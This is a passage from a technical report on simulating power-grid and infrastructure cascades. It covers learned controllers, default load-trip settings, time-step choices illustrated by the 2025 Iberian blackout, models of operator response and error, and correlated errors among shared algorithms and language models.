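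All these guarantees hold for loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, which is the training range. A disaster study needs a proof that also covers the loads expected in the disaster. This is possible in principle because the proof uses the network's parameters and needs no training data, but a wider range usually gives a weaker bound. The modeller also needs the policy file, so the proof can't be done for most sealed supplier models.

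A bound on one output does not by itself show that a system stays safe over many steps, because each action changes the next input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how to extend the same software to the closed loop, including the set of states a controlled system can reach. They note that many earlier methods worked only for systems with a particular structure or became too slow for larger networks.

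### Testing on events the controller has not seen

The modeller can also leave whole categories of emergency out of training, such as every case with two failed lines, and see what the controller does in them. Holding back random hours is a much weaker test, because the training data still includes the hours just before and after each one.

Grid agents have performed poorly outside their training conditions. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) describes agents that struggle to adapt once lines go out of service, and uses an adversary to create harder training scenarios. More recent agents do better. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) tested one on a 20-line grid against all 21,699 combinations of one to five failed lines. They raised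 the load by 25% and added an opponent that kept disconnecting heavily loaded lines. Without an agent, the grid survived 70 time steps on average after one failure, 15 after three and fewer than one after five. With the agent, it survived between 95 and 99.

The agent in this study contains two networks. One runs the grid in quiet periods, and the other takes over when the load on any line passes a threshold. A modeller who fitted an approximation to logs of ordinary days would have captured only the first network.

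These results call for caution. Peter and Korkali built their agent to face an opponent that disconnects lines, so these failures were not entirely new to it. The agent also survived longer after five failures (99.1 steps) than after one (95.1), which is odd if more failures make the task harder. It would be worth finding out why before relying on the test.

Hakke, Boker and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Community Fear in Disasters via Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, tested learned policies on a disaster that was not used to fit their model. The model links power supply, emergency services, false news and public fear, and three agencies learn how to deploy their resources. With the model fitted to Hurricane Harvey, the learned policies cut average fear by about 70%. On data from Hurricane Irma, without refitting, they cut it by about 50%. Hakke and colleagues chose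 the strength of each agency's interventions themselves, so neither percentage is a forecast for a real city. The difference gives a rough idea of how much performance can drop from one hurricane to another, and the drop may be larger for a different kind of disaster, such as an ice storm.

When a supplier trains the controller, the modeller cannot choose which conditions to leave out of training. The best substitute is events that happened after the supplier's last training date. If the controller behaves predictably in those events, the modeller can add their conditions to the recorded range and stop branching there.

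### Defaults for unknown trip settings

Planners often have to run a study before any of this information is available, so they use a default. Data centres are the best-documented example.

ERCOT's *Large Load Stability Studies Whitepaper* (2025) advises that, where a facility's settings are in doubt, planners can assume it disconnects when the voltage falls below 0.75 of normal for 20 milliseconds or longer, and stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. The figures come from a curve the computer industry published to show which voltage dips its equipment should tolerate. ERCOT's field data gave the figures some support. According to ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads*, cryptocurrency facilities in Texas typically cut their consumption when the voltage fell below about 0.75 of normal, though ERCOT had not then identified a large traditional data centre doing so.

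A second figure in circulation, 0.85 of normal for 30 seconds, comes from a footnote in NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026). NERC gives it as an example of the settings that a model of a protective relay might contain, not as a recommended default. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by an engineer who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, treats both figures as values that planners assign when they have nothing better.

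The two settings give opposite results for the Virginia event of July 2024, when the voltage dips were deep but each lasted less than a tenth of a second. Under ERCOT's assumption, all 1,500 MW disconnects at the first dip and stays disconnected. A relay set to 0.85 for 30 seconds never trips, so no load disconnects. In the event itself, most of the load disconnected at the third dip because of dip counters, which neither setting represents.

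Small changes to a single default setting matter almost as much. Kang (2025), in *Status Updates*, simulated faults in western and northern Texas for 2030–31, with 11.3 gigawatts (GW) of large electronic loads in the study area. Kang assumed that the loads would trip after 20 milliseconds at 0.7 of normal voltage, and the worst fault removed 6,452 MW. Lengthening the delay to 70 milliseconds reduced the loss to zero in every event listed, presumably because relays had cleared each fault by then. With the original delay, adding 387 large voltage-support devices to the grid still left a loss of 2,997 MW in the worst case.

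Kang's *Status Update* (December 2025) varied the voltage threshold at which the loads briefly stop drawing power. For the same fault, the simulated drop in load was 7,251 MW with a threshold of 0.8, 3,100 MW at 0.5 and 1,750 MW at 0.2. Branching on the unknown behaviour in this way was useful even though nobody knew the real settings. Frequency performance was worse at 0.8 than at the two lower thresholds, which supported ERCOT's proposal to require loads to keep drawing some power down to 0.5.

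The main argument for pessimistic defaults is that wrongly assuming a load will stay connected is worse than wrongly assuming it will trip. The first error may lose the grid several gigawatts without warning, while the second leads to spending on unnecessary precautions. A pessimistic default also gives owners a reason to disclose their settings, since ERCOT lets a facility replace the default with its real behaviour if it can justify that behaviour. Even so, the default may not be pessimistic enough. In a webinar that May, ERCOT (2025) reported that loads were dropping even during shallow dips, that the size of the drop varied widely between similar dips, and that some facilities might have protection it could not see.

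On the other side, the Power Magazine commentary calls the figures "penalizing by design". The penalties can be large. Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, found four groups of Texas loads that fall short of the proposed ride-through rules and could each lose between 5,438 and 5,957 MW in a single fault. ERCOT's limit is 3,200 MW. None of the groups was drawing that much at the time, but ERCOT said it would write plans to monitor and limit all four. Such a limit would also restrict owners whose equipment would have stayed connected, until they can prove it, and some cannot easily get the evidence from their suppliers.

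No single assumption is pessimistic for every question. A load that disconnects can destabilise an area that exports power, because the area then has more surplus to export. In an area that imports power, the disconnection helps, and the harder case is a load that stays connected while the grid is weak. Assumptions about whether the load returns have the same problem. In ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025), stakeholders asked whether a study had assumed that tripped load stayed offline or came back after a few seconds, as some backup systems allow. Staying offline is worse for frequency in the first minute, but a sudden return can be worse later.

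ERCOT partly addresses this problem in its white paper by asking for two runs. In the first, planners disable all the trip settings to check that the grid can support the load if it stays connected. In the second, the loads trip at the default settings or at settings the owner has justified. A modeller can use the same approach for a learned controller whose fallback is unknown, running the study with two opposite behaviours, such as holding the last action and disconnecting. Other behaviours need to be added only if these two lead to different conclusions.

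ERCOT is now trying to make the defaults unnecessary. *ERCOT Large Load Modeling Requirements and Model Quality Test* (Kang, 2026) describes a proposal under which owners of large loads would submit a model with test results, and makers of backup power units would compare their models with real hardware in a laboratory. The ride-through rules, as proposed in June 2026, would require a computing load to stay connected for at least 0.15 seconds however deep the dip, which is longer than any of the Virginia dips lasted. According to the Power Magazine commentary, the rules took effect on 1 August. An equivalent submission for a learned controller would include the range of training conditions, what triggers each fallback and what the equipment does after a fallback starts.

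## Setting the clock: machine speed and human response time

The result of the Texas simulations in the previous section depended on whether a trip delay was 20 or 70 milliseconds, a difference that a simulation advancing in one-second steps cannot capture. Control-room operators often need minutes to respond, and a coarse clock can give a simulated operator more time than a real one would have.

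### What a coarse step hides

In a simulation with fixed steps, each agent observes the state at the start of a step and its action takes effect by the end. With five-minute steps, as in Grid2Op, two devices that each react to the other within a second can act only once each per step, while the real devices could act 300 times between them in the same five minutes.

An invented high-voltage grid shows how this can affect a result. Reactive power delivers no net energy, but equipment that supplies it raises the voltage and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Three solar plants on this grid absorb reactive power, so the voltage rises by 4 kilovolts (kV) when one disconnects. Each plant has a relay that disconnects it once the voltage has stayed above the relay's setting for one second, and the settings are 430, 434 and 438 kV. A shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power,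 connects automatically 2.5 seconds after the voltage passes 430 kV and lowers it by 6 kV. At time zero, a switching operation elsewhere raises the voltage to 431 kV.

| Seconds | Event | Voltage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switching elsewhere | 431 kV |
| 1 | First plant trips | 435 kV |
| 2 | Second plant trips | 439 kV |
| 2.5 | Reactor connects | 433 kV |

The third plant's relay has counted half of its one-second delay when the voltage drops, so it resets and the plant stays on. The grid loses two plants.

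With a five-minute step, the result depends on how the program updates the devices within the step. If every device reads the voltage at the start, only the first plant trips, the reactor connects, and the voltage ends at 429 kV. If the reactor acts first, the voltage falls to 425 kV and no plant trips. If the program processes the relays first and repeats until nothing more trips, the grid loses all three plants. All three results are wrong, even though the equipment and its settings are correct.

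A reasonable first choice is a time step about a tenth as long as the shortest delay that could affect the outcome. The modeller can then halve the step and run the study again, and if the result changes, the original step was too long.

### Event queues and mixed speeds

Event-driven simulation does away with the fixed step. The program keeps a list of future events, sorted by time, and repeats four operations:

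1. Take the earliest event and move the clock to its time.
2. Apply the event and recalculate the state.
3. Find the devices that now have a reason to act, and add each action to the list at the present time plus that device's delay.
4. Delete any waiting action whose cause has gone, such as the third plant's trip.

The solar example needs only four jumps of the clock, compared with 250 steps of ten milliseconds. Human actions go on the same list of events. If an alarm sounds at noon and the operator takes four minutes to respond, the simulation schedules the operator's action for 12:04 and runs everything due before then first.

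The simulation can jump from one event to the next when the modeller can calculate what happens in between. With the pumps out, the invented town's tank falls to half in three hours, and the program can schedule that moment. After a fault, voltage and frequency swing in ways that no simple formula predicts, so the program has to follow them in small steps and detect when a value crosses a relay's setting. Many programs lengthen the step once the swings die down.

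Multi-rate simulation gives each subsystem its own time step. If a grid model uses a five-millisecond step and a water model a one-minute step, the grid model takes 12,000 steps for each step of the water model. The grid model can hold the pumps' load constant during that minute with little error. But the water model can miss a voltage dip that trips the pumps and ends within the minute, so the grid model should send the water model the time of the trip as well as the voltage.

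To simulate a cascade that lasts hours, a program can model the seconds after a fault in detail until the grid settles, then switch to a steady-state calculation in which simulated operators make corrections, and return to the detailed model when another device trips.

### Actions that fall in the same step

Ties remain even with fairly short steps. In a version of the solar example with one-second steps, the reactor is due at 2.5 seconds, so the program handles it at three seconds, when the third plant's relay also finishes counting. The plant trips unless the program handles the reactor first.

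When two agents act in the same time step and the modeller knows their delays, a shorter step will show which acts first. If the delays are uncertain, the study should run both orders or draw the order at random in repeated runs. The worst choice is to leave the order to an accident of the code. Agents in a simple agent-based program often act in the order they were created. If two towns need the last tanker lorry in the same step, the town created first then gets it in every run, and the results make the other town look more vulnerable.

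Some actions are simultaneous. Companies that submit sealed bids before a deadline cannot see each other's bids, so their agents should all read the same state. A relay that trips half a second after another detects the effects of the first trip, so it should read the updated state.

### Slow and fast cascade phases

*Methodologies for a dynamic probabilistic risk assessment of the fast cascade* (Henneaux, Kirschen and Labeau, 2014) divides a typical blackout into two phases. In the slow phase, a first failure shifts power onto other lines, which heat up much more slowly than electrical changes occur. An overheated line sags and may touch a tree and trip, which loads its neighbours further. The fast phase consists of electrical events and automatic responses. *Reliability analysis of defense plans against slow and fast cascading phenomena* (Panteli, Crossley and Kirschen, 2013) makes a similar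 division and assesses operators in the early stages and automatic protection schemes in the fast ones.

The North American blackout of August 2003 had both phases. In the first, operators had two hours to respond. The first 345-kilovolt line in Ohio failed at 14:02, and by 16:00 five such lines and sixteen smaller ones were out, but staff at the local utility had not understood what was happening because their alarm system had failed. In the second phase, operators had almost no time. After 16:05 the failure crossed the whole north-eastern grid within five minutes, and by 16:13 it had taken 256 power plants offline.

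The slow phase can be much shorter. In September 2011, the loss of one 500-kilovolt line left about 7 million people in the south-western United States and Mexico without power within 11 minutes, and the region's reliability coordinator issued no directives in that time. *Towards Statistical Methods for Minimizing Effects of Failure Cascades* (Liu and Ilic, 2022) gives operators at most 15 minutes to act before a failure spreads.

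If the event list contains both the next automatic trip and the operator's pending action, the fast phase begins when trips start to occur before any person could respond. The modeller therefore does not have to decide in advance when one phase ends.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Operators acted during the slow part of the sequence but could not influence the fast part. As far as the investigation shows, no learned controller was involved. The automatic devices described in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) are relays, plant controls and load-shedding schemes that follow written rules.

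The slow part began at 12:03, when power and voltage started to swing across the peninsula. A second set of swings followed at 12:19. Operators in Spain and France cut Spain's exports, connected more internal lines and set the direct-current link to France to a constant flow. These measures stopped the swings but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they consume. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the swings.

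According to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the control room began switching reactors back on at 12:22, when the voltage was rising. It also called for another gas plant in the south, which needed an hour and a half to start and would have been ready at 14:00. The table below covers the fast part of the blackout, combining ENTSO-E's times with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and from Modern Power Systems.

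| Time | Seconds from 12:32:00 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltage starts to climb; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones cut back or disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada trips, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | Plants near Badajoz trip, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | 77–78 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, removing 928 MW |
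| 12:33:19 | 79 | The peninsula starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The direct-current link disconnects and the system collapses |

The three groups of trips add up to 2,010 MW, though the fall in frequency suggests that about 2,200 MW was lost in those 21 seconds. With the earlier losses, the total exceeded 2,500 MW.

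Each loss raised the voltage, which caused the next loss. Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that reduced output or tripped also did less to hold the voltage down. Some conventional generators absorbed less than they should have. Spain let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kV, close to the level at which plants could disconnect.

At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was in service, but operators had to switch on the rest by hand and did not have time. pv magazine adds that they had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying.

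The automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They respond to low frequency, which normally means too little generation, by disconnecting demand. According to Red Eléctrica, the first step was about 2,000 MW of pumps, at 49.5 hertz. But disconnecting demand also raises voltage, and high voltage was causing the trips. A simulation that represented load shedding only by its effect on frequency would overstate how much it helped.

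Accounts differ on who was at fault. Red Eléctrica, which ran the grid, stresses that generators tripped while grid voltage was within limits and that conventional plants failed to control the voltage. ENTSO-E's panel also found problems with protection settings, but it added the manual reactors and the permitted voltage range. The two accounts overlap enough for a modeller to decide what the simulation must contain.

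The Granada transformer tripped because of overvoltage on its 220-kilovolt side, while the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kV, well inside the limit. A model that compares the main grid's voltage with the plant's trip setting would keep the transformer's 355 MW connected, and the simulated cascade might never start.

In the third group, Red Eléctrica lists trips between 27 and 233 milliseconds apart, so separating them takes a time step of about ten milliseconds or less. One-second steps merge them into one event, and a five-minute step from 12:30 to 12:35 turns the whole cascade into a single jump.

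The order of measurements and events needs the same care. Instruments recorded 435.4 kV at 12:33:16.460, the instant of the first Badajoz trip. Modern Power Systems reports the panel's warning that the trip may already have affected this reading, because of how such instruments calculate and time-stamp values. A modeller who assumed this voltage caused the trip could give the relay the wrong setting.

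Voltage in Spain stayed above 1.1 times normal for 16 seconds, according to the section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The official incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so Spain has no recorded overvoltage violation for the April 2025 blackout, Europe's first caused by overvoltage. A simulation that reports only violations longer than 30 seconds would also miss this overvoltage.

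*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) presents a test that needs less computation than simulating a full collapse. For each possible trip or switching action, the method calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay over the time that relay takes to act, and checks whether the voltage controls respond first. On four benchmark systems and a 2,000-node system built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a second trip within that time. The method's accuracy depends on the relay settings it is given, and in Spain many of those diverged from the requirements.

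The panel also simulated remedies and found that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, while more rotating mass, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept the peninsula's grid synchronized with Europe's. The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors.

### How models have represented operators

Many cascade models leave operators out or assume that they always do the right thing. Anghel, Werley and Motter (2007) were surprised that most earlier models made the operator's response to unpredictable events so simple and predictable. Their own model, in *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics*, includes operators who misjudge how serious a failure is. Later work has mostly added either a delay or a chance of error.

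*Reliability Analysis of Electric Power Systems Using an Object-oriented Hybrid Modeling Approach* (Schläpfer, Kessler and Kröger, 2012) models each grid operator as an agent in a test system of 73 nodes and 120 lines. When a line between two areas overloads, the operators take two minutes to contact each other and a further fixed time to find a solution. The program then calculates the smallest change in generation and demand that removes the overload. On a heavily loaded grid, customers lost about 26% more energy from network splits when the second delay was 30 minutes instead of 15.

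Operators who took five hours still reduced that loss by about 30%, compared with no operators. That reduction seems too large, probably because of how the model treats lines. Each line trips when its flow passes a randomly drawn limit, and a smaller overload can last for hours without harm because the model leaves out heating. The model also leaves out voltage, so it could not have produced the Iberian cascade.

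*The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution* (Bessani, Fanucchi and colleagues, 2016) models operators' response time as a random delay, drawn from a normal distribution each time a fault occurs. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a small local network with 13 branches, each covering 1,000 years. With an instant response, the average customer lost power for 0.953 hours a year. A mean response time of one minute raised this by 0.3%, and a mean of 60 minutes raised it by 19%, to 1.136 hours.

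The increase was almost proportional to the delay because the network was so small that faults rarely overlapped. Bessani and colleagues expect a chain effect in a large system, where a second failure can happen while the operators are still deciding about the first. The researchers also assume that the operators' decision is the best one.

**The error probability can depend on the grid's state.** *Impacts of Operators' Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids during Cascading Failures* (Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues, 2018) models a cascade as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. The state consists of the number of failed lines, the operators' situation on a four-level scale, and whether the cascade has stopped. After each failure, either the cascade stops or one more line fails.

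The error probabilities come from SPAR-H, a method that the US nuclear regulator published for scoring human reliability. It starts from a base rate of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem or 0.001 for carrying out an action, and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as time and stress. Wang and colleagues use those two factors and then reduce the chance that the cascade stops:

chance of stopping = chance with perfect operators × (1 − b × error probability)

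The number b sets how much an error matters at that stage. The table applies their values and the diagnosis base rate to a test grid with 186 lines.

| Level | Failed lines | Time factor | Stress factor | Error probability | b | Multiplier on chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 6–10 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 11–50 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
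| 4 | Over 50 | Too little time | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Losing a large line moves the operators to level 2 or 3 sooner. At level 4, b is zero because nothing the operators do can change the outcome.

With demand at 75% of generating capacity, their formulas give a cascade about a 6% chance of stopping after each failure once nine lines are out. A cascade that has reached 11 failed lines then has about an 8% chance of passing 50 if operators make no errors, and about a 55% chance with the level 3 error probability. In their results at this loading, human error gave the distribution of blackout sizes a heavy tail, so very large blackouts became much less rare. At 90% of capacity, the tail was heavy even without operator error. In a grid with more spare room on its lines and fewer limits on load shedding, the tail stayed light at every loading they tried.

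The size of the effect depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well. Replacing the diagnosis rate with the action base rate lowers the error probability at level 3 from 0.5 to 0.05 and the 55% to about 10%. Wang and colleagues drew on interviews with operators and past blackouts, but b is an adjustable setting.

The model also doesn't track time. It estimates the time available from the number of failed lines, so eleven failures in two hours and eleven in ten seconds give the same error probability. Spain lost generators first and very few lines, so the model would have placed Spain's operators in one of the two calmest levels seconds before the collapse. Wang and colleagues say the model could track generators too, which would help, but it still wouldn't account for the speed of events.

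**Errors combined with optimal power flow.** A simulation can model a competent operator's choices with optimal power flow, which searches for the best settings within the grid's limits. Kamyab, Henneaux and Labeau (2024) combine it with an estimated probability that the operator fails, and separate failure to diagnose the problem from failure to carry out the solution. They applied the method to a standard test grid for New England and varied the base error rate. In a related paper, Kamyab, Labeau and Henneaux (2024) note that operators under stress may also take actions that make the problem worse.

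Suppose the right action disconnects 50 MW of customers, and without it the grid loses 1,000 MW. If operators fail to take it one time in ten, the expected loss is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 145 MW, almost three times the 50 MW expected with perfect operators. A wrong action that loses 2,000 MW would need its own branch.

People become important again during restoration after the collapse, which took up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. This stage can justify a detailed model of the operator, which would be unnecessary for a cascade that ends in seconds. *Optimal Electric Grid Black Start Restoration Subject to Intentional Threats* (Stamber, Arguello and colleagues, 2022) linked an optimiser that plans the order of restoration to a cognitive model of the operator, which carries out the plan as a series of timed actions on a simulated grid.

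### The chance of acting in time

A lognormal distribution suits response times better than a bell curve. It makes the logarithm of the time follow the bell curve, so no time is negative and a few are very long. Two settings define it: the median m, which half of all responses beat, and the spread σ. The chance of acting within a time t is

P = Φ[(ln t − ln m) ÷ σ]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, available in any spreadsheet. As an illustration, take a median of four minutes and σ = 0.8. One response in ten then takes longer than 11 minutes. For 90 seconds, or 1.5 minutes, the formula gives Φ[(0.405 − 1.386) ÷ 0.8] = Φ(−1.23), or about 11%.

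| Time available | Median 4 minutes | Median 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (the main trips in Spain) | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 90 seconds (the whole fast part) | 11% | 36% |
| 15 minutes (a slow phase) | 95% | 99% |

Halving the median, which better displays might do, more than triples the chance of acting within 90 seconds but barely changes the other two rows. In 1,000 simulated runs with the four-minute median, the operator would act within 90 seconds in about 110 runs and within 20 seconds in only one.

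These figures assume that the operator's response time is counted from the start of the trouble. In Spain the main grid's voltage was still within limits when the first transformer tripped, so an alarm set at those limits would have come much later. If operators had reacted only to the Badajoz trips, they would have had about three seconds before the peninsula fell out of step. The formula also gives a small chance of acting within three seconds. No person could read an alarm and act that fast, so the simulation should set a minimum response time.

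An operator who acts in time may still act wrongly, so a modeller can multiply the 11% chance of acting in time by the chance of a correct diagnosis. However, the SPAR-H score already contains a factor for time. With the time factor of 10 and the stress factor of 5, the error probability is 0.5 and the 11% falls to 5.5%, which counts the shortage of time twice. With the stress factor alone, the error probability is 0.05 and the result is about 10%.

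The equipment adds its own delay. A reactor connects soon after someone gives the order, while the gas plant that Red Eléctrica called needed 90 minutes. If two operators respond independently, the chance that at least one acts within 90 seconds would be 21%, but if both are waiting for the same alarm, it may stay close to the 11% for a single operator.

### What automation changes

If software switched the reactors instead of a person, the response could take a few seconds, as in the solar example. A person would then be needed mainly when the software stopped or did something wrong. They would first have to find out what state the grid was in and what the software had already done, whereas someone who had been switching reactors all morning would know which were available.

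The simplest way to represent this takeover delay is to add a fixed time before the response begins. A one-minute delay leaves only 30 of the 90 seconds and, with the four-minute median, lowers the chance of acting in time from 11% to about 0.5%. The delay should start when the software hands over or the operator notices a fault, which could be long after the failure if the controller gives no alert.

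Reading alarms can use up the same minutes. Suppose a disturbance sets off 40 alarms at once, only one of them matters, and an operator needs 15 seconds to read each. If the important alarm is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, an average of 19.5 others come before it, a wait of nearly five minutes. Software that sorts alarms could put the important one first, but the simulation should then include cases where it sorts them wrongly. SPAR-H multiplies the error rate by 50 when a display is missing or misleading, a condition that fits Ohio in 2003 fairly well.

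Operators who rarely handle disturbances themselves may also be less experienced when the software cannot cope, and SPAR-H raises the error rate tenfold for low experience or training. Whether that factor applies to a particular control room is a judgement, so the study should include runs with and without it.

A response-time model that starts at the first trip also leaves out everything operators did earlier. In Spain, switching and export cuts had already raised the voltage in the half hour before the trips began. A study of that day has to start by 12:03, with simulated operators whose actions damp the swings and raise the voltage as those of the real operators did.

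## Modelling errors that many controllers share

A shared error occurs when many controllers go wrong at once because they have a model, data source, design or supplier in common. For example, copies of the same program tend to make the same mistake at the same time when given similar inputs, whereas a human operator who misjudges a disturbance makes one mistake in one control room.

### Why independent errors cancel

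Suppose that 1,000 controllers each set the output of one site, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation σ of 1 MW. If the errors are independent, most overshoots offset an undershoot at another site.

The size of the total error comes from squaring the sum of all N errors. The result has N terms in which an error multiplies itself, each averaging σ², and N(N − 1) terms in which it multiplies another controller's error. The second kind averages ρσ², where ρ is the pairwise correlation: 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always match. So

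variance of the total = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

variance of the average = σ² × [(1 − ρ) ÷ N + ρ]

Adding controllers shrinks only the first term in the brackets, so the variance cannot fall below ρσ², which is called the variance floor.

| Correlation ρ | Typical total error of 1,000 controllers | Independent controllers whose average would be as uncertain |
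|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 MW | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 318 MW | 10 |
| 0.5 | 707 MW | 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 MW | 1 |

If the errors of any two controllers have a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in their records, the total error is ten times what it would be if their errors were independent. Doubling the number of controllers to 2,000 would then lower the typical error of the average only from 0.318 to 0.317 MW.

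The formula gives the typical size of the total error but not how bad the worst days are. Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 controllers disconnects its 1 MW on 1% of days, and that a tenth of those disconnections come from a single fault that hits all of them. The correlation is again about 0.1. The average loss is 10 MW a day, with a standard deviation of about 31 MW. A modeller who drew the daily loss from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would almost never see a loss above 150 MW, but the system loses all 1,000 MW on about one day in 1,000. A simulation therefore needs to model smoothly varying errors separately from faults that are either on or off.

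### When a more accurate algorithm makes everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on closely similar ones. The usual worry is that an unexpected shock will make them all fail at once. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that it can also do harm without such a shock, using a model in which two firms hire from the same pool of candidates and each can use either its own judgement or a more accurate shared algorithm.

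The same logic applies to repair crews. Two companies with one crew each face three suspected leaks. Repairing them would save 200, 100 and 0 cubic metres a day, since the last is a false alarm. The companies choose in random order, and each sends its crew to the highest leak on its list that is still free. Each company can write its own list or buy software that gives every customer the same one. In one of the paper's ranking models, a list becomes less likely with each pair of leaks it puts in the wrong order. If each wrong pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.5 for a company's own list and by 0.46 for the software's, the biggest leak comes first on 57% of the companies' lists and 60% of the software's. The table gives the water that a company can expect to save, in cubic metres a day.

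| This company uses | Rival uses its own list | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Its own list | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| The software | 127.7 | 123.6 |

The software is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies buy it and each saves 123.6. Each would have saved 124.1 if both had kept their own lists. When the companies share a list, the second crew goes to the list's second entry and learns nothing new about the two remaining leaks, whereas a crew with its own list brings a fresh opinion about them.

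The loss in this example is less than half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples also show modest losses, about 4% in one case with three candidates and a drop in payoff from 0.552 to 0.551 in another with three firms. The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In one standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, it can be better than independence.

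Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that algorithmic monoculture is less dangerous than critics suppose. (Raghavan is an author of both papers.) Three of their objections concern accuracy. First, independent errors are an unrealistic standard of comparison, because people and rival algorithms already make many of the same mistakes. Second, firms that would gain from independent information will seek it out, which limits the damage. Third, a single algorithm can combine everyone's information. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, separate rankings came a close second, and an ordinary shared ranking came last. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) supports the second objection with a tight bound on the loss in one hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there "seems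 to not pose a grave risk".

The criticism that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a monoculture explores too little. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality, each taking whichever looked better so far. The group more often failed to identify the better option when everyone saw the same history than when several groups kept separate histories. Forty towns whose valve software always leaves the factory connected have the same problem, since none learns what would have happened if it had shut the valve.

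These arguments carry over to infrastructure only in part. In the hiring models the number of jobs is fixed, so a candidate whom one firm overlooks leaves room for someone else, and the outcome of interest is the average quality of hires. In infrastructure, an empty tank in one town does not leave more water for another, and damage can rise sharply once losses pass a threshold. An averaged algorithm is also still one product, so a faulty update reaches every customer. Modellers can reasonably give monoculture a low priority when they study ordinary efficiency, but not when they study blackouts.

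### How often language models make the same mistake

Most published measurements of shared errors in AI concern language models, which are easy to test on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

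Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much 38 models agreed on wrong answers across ten benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models whose writing was most alike, judged by how well one text helps to compress the other, averaged 0.167. The least alike pairs averaged 0.086, still above chance.

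Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a much higher figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models when they forecast 568 events. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 is partly due to Spiro measuring error as the forecast minus what happened. Two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 30% chance would have identical errors whether or not it occurred, so their correlation would be 1 although neither had made a mistake. The models were also fairly old.

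### A simulated market of AI traders

Multiple-choice tests leave out the effect of many agents acting on the same system. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied that effect with language models as traders. They split each trader's action into two parts:

action = λ × gap + remainder

The gap is the difference between an asset's true value and its price. The gap sensitivity, λ, measures how strongly a trader pushes the price towards the true value. At a price of $100 and a value of $120, the gap is $20, so a trader with λ = 1.5 buys 30 units. The remainder is the part of a trader's order that the gap does not explain, such as a reaction to a recent trend. Remainders that are independent across traders cancel in the market as a whole, but correlated ones leave an average error that does not fall to zero however many traders there are.

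Ross and colleagues tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap, the recent price movement, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers per scenario, removed the part due to the gap and correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs had more strongly correlated remainders. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 47% of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by users' ratings of chatbots, and 58% when it was measured by a knowledge and reasoning test. Coming from the same company had no significant effect. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of such models would not lower it below 0.010, about half.

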